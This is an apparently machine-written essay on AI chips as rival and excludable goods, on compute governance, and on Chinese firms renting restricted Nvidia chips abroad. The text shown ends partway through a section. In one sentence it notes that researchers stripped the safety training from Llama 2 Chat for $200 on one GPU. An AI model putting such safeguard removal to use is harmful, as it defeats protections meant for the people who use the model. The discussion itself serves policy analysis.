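# AI chips as rival and excludable goods, and what cloud rental changes

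## Rival goods, excludable goods and the parts of an AI system

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence. Most are graphics processors (GPUs), installed by the thousand in data centres. Developers need them to train a model and to run it each time it answers someone. Nearly everything else in an AI system is information: the text and images the model learned from, the code that trained it, and the file of learned numbers that is the finished model. Anyone who has that file can copy it, but making another chip requires a chip factory.

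That difference affects who can use AI and who can stop them. Cloud rental complicates the difference, because a customer can use a chip for months from another continent. Economists developed the vocabulary for such questions decades ago, using examples such as bread, lighthouses and swimming pools.

### Two properties of a good

A good is *rival* if one person's use of it leaves less for others at the same time. It is *excludable* if its holder can keep others from using it at reasonable cost. Economists identified these two properties separately.

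In 1954, Paul Samuelson defined what he named a collective consumption good. Each person's consumption of such a good "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry. The amounts of bread that people eat add up to the total, so $X = \sum_i x_i$, whereas everyone consumes the whole of a collective good, so $X = x_i$ for every person $i$. This definition covers only rivalry. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* credits Richard Musgrave with combining rivalry and excludability in a single definition in 1969, and traces the familiar two-by-two table to Musgrave and Musgrave in 1973.

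| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea | Public good: street lighting |

In *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, Buchanan (1965) treated Samuelson's private and public goods as the two ends of a scale, with club goods between them. He described each good by the number of people who share it as well as its quantity. In an invented example, a group of families splits the $10,000 yearly cost of a swimming pool equally. The tenth family to join cuts each family's share from about $1,111 to $1,000, and the others will probably accept some extra crowding to save $111. The twentieth family saves them only about $26 each. Under Buchanan's rule, the club should stop growing when the crowding from one more family would outweigh the savings in dues. A good is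 private if the best club size is one and public if it is infinite.

Buchanan applied the same reasoning to a pair of shoes. Only one person can wear them at a time, but several people can share them over a week. Whether a good is rival can therefore depend on the period considered, which matters when counting how many users one chip can serve.

According to Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, Buchanan wanted a different theory of how people should pay for what they share and was not trying to define a category of goods. Economists still made club goods a category, and their usual definition (excludable and non-rival) omits crowding. For computing, it is better to define a club good as an excludable good that several people can share with little loss until it becomes crowded.

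Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, took both properties into the theory of economic growth. His standard example of a non-rival input is a design. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a hard disk drive, builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000 it needs a second factory and another 100 workers. It does not need a second design. If $A$ stands for the design and $X$ for the rival inputs, then

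$$F(A, \lambda X) = \lambda F(A, X),$$

which means that doubling the factories and workers alone is enough to double the output. Suppose that the firm doubles the engineering hours as well, and gets a 30-megabyte drive out of them where it had a 20-megabyte one. Now it has doubled every input and tripled the storage it produces.

Romer addressed the objection that a design is always stored on a rival physical object, such as a sheet of paper or a disk. Copying the design costs almost nothing compared with creating it, and his argument works just as well if the cost of copying is close to zero rather than exactly zero. He contrasted this with a person's ability to add, which is tied to one body. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first.

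Romer called rivalry "a purely technological attribute", while excludability depends on both technology and the law. His claim about rivalry is slightly too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether one cinema-goer spoils the film for another depends on their tastes and on who sits in front of whom. But excludability changes far more. Anyone with a receiver could listen to the radio until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the state prosecutes theft. Cost alone can determine whether a good is excludable. Romer's example is a parking space outside a shopping centre, which is fully rival but not worth guarding.

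### Where each part of an AI system falls

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI and bases its case for governing AI through chips partly on how they differ. *Data* is what a model learns from. *Algorithms* are the methods, written as code, that determine the model's structure and how it learns. *Compute* is the computing work that chips can do, measured in operations. Skilled people combine the three to produce a trained model, which its developer stores as a file of learned numbers called *weights*.

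| Part | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Yes, though users may share it | Yes, by whoever holds it | Private, or club if shared |
| Compute | Yes, operation by operation | Yes, through the chip | Private |
| Unpublished data and algorithms | No | While the secret lasts | Club, without the crowding |
| Published data and algorithms | No | Barely | Public |
| Closed weights | No | Until somebody leaks or steals them | Club, without the crowding |
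| Open weights | No | Barely, beyond licence terms | Public |

A chip is excludable because whoever holds it can unplug it. In practice, the holder can refuse users' instructions without unplugging the chip, because it controls the network connection they arrive through. Intruders sometimes gain access, but Sastry and colleagues note that the holder can shut them out once it notices them, which it cannot do to someone who has taken a copy of a file.

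Data and algorithms are harder to classify, because publishing them moves them from one cell of the table to another. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) treats data as non-rival, which is uncontroversial because a second developer can train on the same archive without using any of it up. How excludable data is varies by source, since a hospital restricts access to its records while a public website is mostly open.

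Weights raise the same difficulty, with more money at stake. A developer can keep them to itself only until they leak, and a leak is very hard to reverse. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or insiders could steal even unreleased weights. They grade excludability as high for compute, medium for data and for trained models, and low for algorithms. These grades are judgements, but the order is plausible because a developer can guard one file more easily than an idea that its former employees remember.

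Nothing in the table is a common-pool resource. The closest example might be a university computing cluster without quotas, where every job slows down the others and the university turns nobody away. But the university could impose quotas, so the cluster is open only because the university chooses to keep it open.

### Chip, compute and weights

People often use "compute" and "chips" interchangeably, and use "model" for both the weights and the service that runs on them. This causes a lot of confusion about rivalry.

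The chip is a durable object with an owner and a location. Its compute is a flow. For example, a chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second can do $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ in an hour. If it stands idle for that hour, those operations are lost, just as a hotel can no longer sell last night's empty room. The weights are a stock. They do not wear out, and running the model does not use them up.

Unlike a chip, a model's weights can be copied in minutes. A model with 500 billion parameters (the learned numbers), each stored in two bytes, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link rated at 10 gigabits a second would transfer the file in 800 seconds at full speed. Real links run somewhat slower, so the transfer takes about 15 minutes. There are then two complete copies, and the first is as good as it was before. If everyone who has the file sends it to one new person in each round, over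 a link of the same speed, ten rounds produce 1,024 copies in about two and a half hours.

A chip's design is as easy to copy as any other file, but each additional chip has to be made in a factory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this distinction with steam engines, where the idea of one is a public good while each actual engine is both rival and excludable.

But each of the 1,024 copies needs chips to run. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so running all of them at once would take tens of thousands. In terms of Romer's disk-drive example, the weights are the design and the chips are the factories. To serve twice as many answers in the same way, a company needs about twice as many chips, but it doesn't need to train the model again.

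*Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) calls a trained model non-rival because its owner can deploy it to one user or to a million with minimal additional cost. This is true of the weights but not of the answers, since each answer takes operations on a chip and a million users ask for a great many. Many AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word, and Sastry and colleagues explain this as a way to account for the compute behind each output. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) draws a better distinction, treating inference, the running of a trained model, as rival only when one more user consumes capacity or energy. One more user of a full data centre consumes both, while one more user of a half-empty one uses electricity but displaces nobody.

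*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) tries to measure how non-rival each language model is. It assigns the model a congestion point $q^*$ and defines its non-rivalry as $q^*/(q^* + Q)$, where $Q$ is the number of users. A service with a congestion point of 100 million and 100 million actual users would score 0.5. This is a sensible way to describe a service, and it resembles Buchanan's pool, but it does not work for a model's weights. The paper uses API rate limits as a proxy for capacity and counts of monthly users or downloads as a proxy for load. On these measures Qwen, whose weights anyone may download, scores 0.30, while the closed ChatGPT scores 0.50. That cannot be right for the weights, because downloading Qwen leaves no less of it for the next person. The score may instead reflect how busy a service's chips are.

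### Buying, renting and paying for answers

A *provider* is a company that holds chips and rents out their use. It houses, powers and cools them, and connects them to a network. A customer can instead buy chips outright, which gives it all the compute they will ever produce and the ability to exclude everyone else. Renting is more common. Under *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS), the customer rents raw computing capacity and runs its own software on it, often including its own weights, but the chips stay in the provider's building and the provider can cut the connection. When the rental ends, the customer can copy its weights out in a quarter of an hour but has no further claim on the chips. A person who pays for a model's answers gets less than someone who buys or rents chips, because they only send a question and receive text, and never hold the weights or choose what software the chips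 run. The company that sells the answers may itself be running its weights on chips rented from a provider.

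## The view that chips are the easiest input to control

In February 2024, Sastry and eighteen other researchers from universities, non-profit institutes and OpenAI argued that governments could influence AI most effectively through its chips. They credit Tim Hwang with a 2018 version of the idea, but later writers usually cite their paper for the claim that compute is excludable.

Their argument starts from the fact that anyone who wants to run a computation on an AI chip must either have the chip or rent it from a company that does. In both cases, the holder can refuse everyone else, if necessary by unplugging the chip.

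A government with no chips of its own gets this power second-hand, by telling the holder what to do.

### How the inputs compare

Excludability is one of four properties that Sastry and colleagues think make compute easy to govern. The others are detectability (large data centres are hard to hide), quantifiability (chips can be counted and their speed measured) and the small number of companies in the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues grade compute, data, algorithms, talent and the finished model on all four.

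| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Excludability** | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Detectability** | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| **Quantifiability** | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| **Supply chain concentration** | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The paper gives no scoring method for these judgements. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a blog post summarising the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that several co-authors work at OpenAI and that readers are right to suspect bias towards AI developers. They add that co-authors do not necessarily endorse every statement in the paper.

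The "medium" for trained models is the least informative grade, because it covers both closed and open weights. Talent is as rival as a chip, since a researcher can't spend the same day working for two companies, but researchers are harder to control. Governments can grant or refuse visas and pay for training, but civil liberties rightly limit what else they can do. Researchers can also withhold their own work. Sastry and colleagues mention the Google employees whose protests led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US defence contract.

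### Why information is harder to withhold

The case for controlling chips rests mostly on the difficulty of controlling the alternatives, data and algorithms. Both suffer from what Sastry and colleagues, borrowing a phrase, call the "copy problem". Deleting a paper from a website, for example, doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Societies try to prevent unwanted copying with intellectual property law, contracts and criminal penalties, but these are harder to enforce across national borders. Such rules may also backfire, because law-abiding developers at home will obey them while criminals and foreign rivals carry on.

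Their historical example is RSA, an encryption method that three MIT researchers devised in 1977. The US government tried to restrict access to it in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues give the episode one sentence and refer readers to an appendix that is about uranium and contains nothing on RSA. RSA is still a reasonable example of a published algorithm, because it can be written down in a few lines of arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence about algorithms that a company has never published. Sastry and colleagues also note that OpenAI revealed far less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2, and they expect leading developers to become more secretive about their methods. Rating all algorithms "low" may therefore be too harsh.

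The uranium comparison supports the argument better. States have found it hard to build nuclear weapons even with information about the design, because enriching uranium takes large, expensive plants. International inspectors concentrate on those plants and the material that passes through them. Chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear equipment, because a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, whereas each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips are harder to detect at borders because they aren't radioactive. Sastry and colleagues also concede that nuclear history has no parallel to the release of a model's weights, which lets others use the model without the expense of training it.

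Controlling AI chips also affects few other people. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

### What rivalry adds, and what excludability adds

Heim and colleagues write that chips, as physical goods, "can be given to or taken away from specific actors". Giving and taking away depend on different properties, which the literature tends not to distinguish.

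Because chips are rival goods, a government can allocate their use. If a climate project uses a chip for an hour, an advertising company can't use it for that hour. A government can give everyone access to a dataset by publishing it, but it can't do the same with a data centre's limited computing time. Sastry and colleagues therefore doubt that open access would be a good way to get compute to socially useful projects. Universities and non-profits already struggle to compete with richer companies for a limited supply, so a government that wants to help them has to subsidise their use or reserve compute for them.

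Their most ambitious version is a "compute reserve". A government, or several together, would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market prices, then resell or lease them at whatever pace it considered safe. In one of their examples, the reserve decides that AI is advancing somewhat too quickly, fills only half of each order from the past six months, and keeps the remaining chips for at least another six months. Meanwhile, it could earn some money by letting people use those chips for graphics. The serious drawbacks they list include higher prices, chips that lose value while the reserve holds them, and great power for whoever runs it.

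Rivalry is also the basis of their suggestion for building trust between hostile countries. The countries could contribute steadily more to a joint AI project, and the more each one contributed, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of the same size. This works for chips because a chip in the joint project is not available for a secret one. It would not work for algorithms, since a country could share all its algorithms and still use them in private.

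Because chips are excludable, a regulator could threaten to have a developer's access to compute cut off if the developer breaks safety rules. It could also set conditions in advance, such as requiring audit results before a developer rents enough chips for a large deployment. Neither measure depends on chips being rival. A film streaming service can cancel a subscription even though one more viewer costs it almost nothing.

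But cancelling a subscription doesn't benefit the other subscribers, while cancelling a chip rental frees the chips for someone else. A provider loses very little by turning a customer away when others are waiting for chips, but if chips are plentiful, the ones that customer would have rented sit idle and earn nothing.

### Later versions of the claim

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the most confident restatement of this view. It compares compute to oil, describing both as scarce, concentrated and controllable, and puts the US share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%. Its best evidence that states can control compute is that the United States already does so through export controls, "meaningfully, albeit not perfectly". That claim is more modest and better supported than a grade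 of "high".

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also begins by calling compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but by excludable Ansari means that export controls and licensing can restrict access to advanced chips. This gives the power to exclude to the state rather than to whoever can unplug the hardware. Ansari then examines which of 20 proposed mechanisms already exist. Governments and providers can already use export controls and cut off cloud customers. Off-switches inside the chip still need research, and Ansari expects such hardware enforcement to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, chipmaking may be less concentrated. On this account, compute is excludable today mainly at the point of sale and at the provider's network, and how long that lasts depends on how long a few companies dominate production.

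Researchers who study how countries could verify compliance with an AI treaty also prefer to track chips, though largely for other reasons. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories matter for making AI chips. A state could probably hide a site with 5,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip), which draws about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. Twenty such sites could together do the work of a 100,000-chip data centre if developers learn to train one model across many locations. Inspecting every data centre would also be wasteful and politically awkward, because more than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI and some data centres run classified government networks.

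*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares compute with data, algorithms, staff, electricity and water, and also concludes that compute is the best thing to count. It considers how specialised each resource is and how much physical space it takes up, because inspectors can count something large and specialised without prying into unrelated business. Algorithms are fairly specialised but take up almost no space, and electricity needs large power plants but has many other uses. The paper does not grade excludability, and its argument would hold even if nobody could switch a chip off, so it supports ranking compute first but is not evidence that compute is excludable.

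The contrast between chips and data has become less sharp. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the claim that compute is the most governable part of AI, but points out that people have to maintain open datasets by documenting them, managing consent and defending the licences. That labour is rival even though the data is not. The supply of good, openly licensed data is shrinking as rights-holders restrict its use for training, so data may be getting more excludable, at least for developers who respect the restrictions.

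### What the view assumes

To withhold chips, a government has to know who has them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine this in *How to Catch a GPU*, using figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

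Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, although Epoch looked only for large sites that it could check from public sources.

Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about controlling chips in known, monitored buildings. If inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. Hidden chips are harder to control because they have to be found first. In the one open study Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning. If the owner is actively hiding the chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule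 out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

The holder must also be willing to refuse access. Sastry and colleagues admit that providers have a financial reason to give access too freely, and would prefer regulators to make the decisions and providers to carry them out. That may work for a cloud company under the regulator's jurisdiction, though critics doubt that it would when chips are rented across borders. It doesn't work when the government wants to stop the holder itself. The excludability that makes compute governable then helps the holder, because a company or state that runs its own data centre can keep using its chips while shutting out everyone else, possibly including inspectors.

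Finally, withholding chips achieves little if there is an easy substitute for them. Sastry and colleagues list several, including larger numbers of weaker chips, gaming processors linked together, and better algorithms that need less compute. Some dangerous uses may not need many chips at all. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than $10^{23}$ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. Another group of researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public, with one GPU and $200. Sastry and colleagues reply that their approach suits the most capable models, which will keep needing the most compute as long as scaling continues to improve models.

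IAPS responds similarly to those who saw the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that chips matter less. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 for roughly a tenth of the training cost, but developers tend to use such savings to train bigger models and serve more people. IAPS argues that if a shortage of chips were really an advantage, countries would be taxing chip imports and companies would be selling off their chips. The argument is convincing about who will lead the field, but much weaker on whether somebody with few chips can eventually build what the leaders have today. That second question is the one that matters if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach.

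Better algorithms also make chip holders harder to identify. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 H100s now will need about 1,000 in two years. Satellites can probably find a building that holds 10,000 H100s, but 1,000 would fit in a building with the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

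## The view that renting chips defeats the control

A developer that can't buy advanced chips doesn't need to hide any if it can rent them abroad. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China since 2022, but until November 2026 most Chinese companies could lawfully rent the same chips in countries such as Malaysia. Many who support the controls see this as a loophole big enough to defeat the controls.

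Two US congressmen, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, made this case in June 2026 when they introduced a bill about cloud providers. Gottheimer said that China must not escape export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy" (IANS, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, accused China of seeking "backdoor access to U.S. data centres" to train its models. In April, his committee had published a report on the "legal and illegal means" by which it believes China is building up its AI industry (Pearson, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*, 2026). The congressmen wanted to change the law because renting was mostly legal.

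### Why the location of a chip may not matter

The US government restricts chip sales mainly because advanced AI has military uses. But what a developer needs from a chip is its operations, and it can get those over a network. Suppose that it rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, and that each performs $10^{15}$ operations a second at full speed but averages 40% of that. The developer gets

$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds}) \approx 3 \times 10^{25}$$

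operations, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. Sending 40 terabytes of training text to the data centre takes about nine hours over a 10-gigabit link. Copying the finished weights home takes about a quarter of an hour. The chips never move.

China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the investor Stephen Wu as saying that US controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, could comply fully with those controls while a customer in Shenzhen used it.

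Renting could even get a Chinese company more chips, and newer ones, than buying would. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, notes that US licences for Nvidia's H200 reportedly capped each Chinese customer at 75,000 chips, and that the newer Blackwell chips were not for sale to China. Neither limit applied to rentals. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). That lease is a third larger than the reported cap on purchases, and data centres of this kind have Blackwell chips such as the B300.

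Chinese companies could also rent from data centres inside the United States, as Gottheimer and Moolenaar discussed, although most documented cases are in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues for closing both routes together, because restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones.

The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes the strongest claim, describing remote access as "effectively rendering export controls on such chips impotent". It then weakens this claim by saying that the delay on long-distance connections probably prevents Chinese companies from using these chips for large-scale training. The delay probably doesn't prevent this, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and it makes little difference if the customer's instructions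 arrive a tenth of a second late. Data-centre workers interviewed for *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, said that many Chinese companies train their models abroad, where the best chips are, and run them at home, where weaker chips are good enough.

### What Chinese companies rent

The evidence comes mostly from journalists, officials and loan documents, and few of the cases have a public chip count. Tencent's lease is the clearest case. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a cluster in Johor with Oracle, and ChinaTalk considers its size the largest unknown in its estimate of Chinese rentals. INF Tech, a Chinese AI company, reportedly uses Nvidia chips in Indonesia. ChinaTalk gives that deployment a narrower range than the others because it regards the number of GPUs as confirmed. DAMAC, a company from the United Arab Emirates, has reportedly supplied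 Nvidia computing capacity to Alibaba.

Thailand became the best-known location in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had trained its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s there to get around US export controls. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that came close to the best American models on several tests. By August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, was mapping how Chinese firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, as Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026).

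The most disputed case is Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes it as "suspected of selling remote access to U.S. AI chips to Chinese companies". Reuters' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) also mentions suspicions that Megaspeed helped Chinese customers get access to restricted chips, and adds that the company denies illegally diverting chips to China. Diverting a restricted chip means sending the hardware into China, so the denial doesn't cover remote access, which Megaspeed could have sold without diverting any chips. Diversion was illegal throughout, whereas selling remote access to a Chinese company usually wasn't illegal until November 2026.

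On 12 November 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad. Its three unnamed sources said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity, that some companies had already contacted data-centre operators, and that smaller AI labs were thinking of approaching the large providers in Southeast Asia. The companies feared that a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help a bill on remote access pass the US Senate. Before the Senate acted, the Commerce Department announced on 16 November that data centres outside the United States would need a licence to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese customers. The rule took effect three days later.

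### How much of China's compute is rented

Nobody outside the providers knows exactly how much of their compute serves firms based in China. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies for the share, and none would disclose it.

Analysts therefore estimate it, usually in "H100-equivalents". They divide a chip's peak speed by an H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. ChinaTalk gave each known overseas cluster a range of possible sizes, added an allowance for undiscovered ones, and ran a simulation that drew repeatedly from those ranges. The middle result was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 0.9 million that Chinese chipmakers had supplied. ChinaTalk calls this part of its work "the mother of all uncertainties".

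King set an upper limit by subtraction. About 20 million H100-equivalents were sold from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds leaves about 16 million, excluding what the leading US labs use leaves about 11 million, and further deductions leave about 9 million that anybody could rent. This limit covers the whole market, so it is of very little use for estimating how much Chinese customers rent. King's lower figure, 670,000, comes from reported rentals, and King thinks it is probably close to the truth if the reports are accurate.

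In a more recent estimate, published in October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put remote access at about 24% of the compute of Chinese AI companies and smuggled chips at another 22%, according to 정's *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (2026). Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts the overseas share at roughly 30%, as Kok, Yew and Ng report in *Jensen Huang is back* (2026).

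| Estimate | Compute used abroad, in H100-equivalents | Share of Chinese AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 1.03 million (range 0.6 to 1.8 million) | About 36% |
| King, May 2026 | 0.67 to 9 million, probably near the low end | No estimate |
| IFP, for the end of 2026 | About 1 million | About 24% |
| IFP, for the end of 2027 without new restrictions | 2.8 million | About 32% |
| Hutong Research, November 2026 | No estimate | About 30% |

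The 36% and 32% are each source's rented compute divided by its total. ChinaTalk's figure is the least certain of the shares. If its other numbers are right, the share would be 25% at the low end of its range for rented compute and 50% at the high end.

The rented share also depends on the unit used to count chips. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk points out that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model. Counting each H20 as one H100 would reduce the rented share from 36% to about 25%.

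Chinese companies seem to have gotten between a quarter and a third of their AI compute from abroad in 2026. ChinaTalk and King agree fairly well on the amount, but both rely on public reports of the same deals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

### Who can refuse the customer

"Renting abroad" covers arrangements that differ widely in who can refuse access to the chips. In the simplest, a Chinese company's own subsidiary holds them. ChinaTalk's total for remote access includes clusters that Chinese entities built abroad, although a company that uses its own subsidiary's chips isn't really renting. These chips are as excludable as any others, but no independent provider can refuse access, because the subsidiary is part of the company that wants it. The host country could still intervene, and the chipmaker could have declined to sell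 the chips.

An independent provider such as Oracle is a real outside gatekeeper because it has other customers, must obey US law, and would survive the loss of a Chinese tenant. While AI chips are scarce, it could also find another tenant for the capacity. TechSpot notes that US rules let non-Chinese operators in permitted countries buy restricted chips and resell access to them. A data-centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and a lawful arrangement. The provider could still refuse these customers, but at the time it had little reason to.

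The hardest arrangement to judge is a provider set up mainly to serve one Chinese customer. Kok and colleagues describe a proposed $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. A provider that needs one customer's payments to cover its debt may be legally free to refuse that customer but unable to afford to, which makes it a weak check on the customer's access to chips even if it is formally independent.

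Financial links can also make a provider less independent. According to Singapore business filings that Reuters reviewed, an Alibaba subsidiary called Apex Enterprise Solutions financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. Financing a company isn't the same as controlling it, and the filings don't show that Megaspeed existed mainly for Alibaba or any other Chinese customer. But an outsider judging either company's independence would want to know about the link.

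Ownership can be hard to establish. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, used trade data and corporate records to trace who was behind a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under US scrutiny. A cloud provider that rents to a subsidiary or an intermediary may have the same difficulty identifying its customer.

A provider that depends on one customer may face more pressure from its lenders and suppliers than it puts on the customer. After the November rule, bankers paused work on the Malaysian loan, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. This kind of pressure is an effective way to stop a data centre from growing, but it has much less effect on chips that are already installed and running.

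The totals above are therefore hard to interpret. ChinaTalk's total combines chips held by large independent providers with chips held by subsidiaries and single-customer companies, but a million H100-equivalents would be much easier to cut off if the large independent providers held them.

### Whether renting defeats exclusion

Rented compute is still rival, since Oracle can't sell anyone else the operations that Tencent is using. The rush to reserve capacity in November makes sense only because other customers could take it first. King's subtraction also depends on rivalry, since it is valid only if Chinese labs can't use the compute that American labs are using.

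Renting doesn't make chips non-excludable either. The provider can still refuse a customer, so a renter gets past the control only if the provider is willing to serve it, doesn't know who the renter is, or has no duty to turn it away. Before November 2026 many providers were willing and few had such a duty. Caijing explains that US export rules dealt mainly with goods crossing borders, so a Chinese company that sent computing jobs to legally bought chips in Southeast Asia usually broke no rule. But a company on a US blacklist could not rent restricted compute without permission, and a customer that deceived a provider about who controlled it could be committing an offence.

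The loophole was therefore mostly in the law. The US government had restricted sales of the chips to Chinese companies without telling those who held the chips abroad to exclude those companies. Supporters of the loophole argument can accept this, since Gottheimer and Moolenaar were asking for a new law. But it undermines the stronger claim that a network connection makes it impossible to control who uses a chip.

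Chinese companies' reactions after the rule took effect support both sides. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access could delay a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model and that "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba warned that it might scale back its long-term data-centre plans. According to 정, Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it lost its overseas compute. The companies wouldn't have been so worried if renting had been a minor supplement, so the old controls were leaving out something important. But they were worried because someone else could now refuse them access, which would be impossible if renting had put the chips beyond anyone's control.

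This evidence is only weeks old, and most of it is about what companies expect. Existing providers have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving the customers covered by the rule. The companies also have an interest in how investors and governments see the restrictions, and they could use a chip shortage to excuse a late model.

If the aim of the controls is to keep a large lead in total compute, renting has also weakened them without defeating them. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, according to the Russian-language ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The US lead in models is much smaller, at about six and a half months. IFP attributes part of China's success to distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), which better control of chip rentals would not stop.

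The loophole argument is more convincing if the aim is to stop a developer from building one particular dangerous model. The developer then needs only temporary access to a small share of the world's chips, which in the earlier example is 10,000 chips for 90 days. If the provider discovers on day 100 that it should have refused, it can rent the chips to someone else, but the developer already has the model's weights.

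## The view that renting keeps control with the provider

When the provider in that example cuts off its customer on day 100, it still has 10,000 working chips. If it had sold them, it could not have cut off the customer's access. Some researchers therefore think the United States should rent chips to China rather than sell them.

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) states this view most bluntly. It appeared days after President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. It argues that sold chips are "gone forever", while remote access would give Chinese customers almost everything they want from a chip and let American companies cut them off. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published an article opposing chip exports that similarly contrasts chips with electricity. A power company keeps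 control of the supply, but a chip is a "one-off input" that runs whatever code its owner chooses.

### How the argument developed

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University took up the subject early, in 2023. Its paper *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* advised against restricting Chinese customers' use of cloud computing, mainly because the restrictions seemed unworkable. BIS regarded cloud computing as a service, which its rules on goods didn't cover, and providers had no duty to find out where their customers were. CSET didn't argue for renting over selling, but it suggested that cloud access might allow "more fine-grained controls" than further bans on physical chips.

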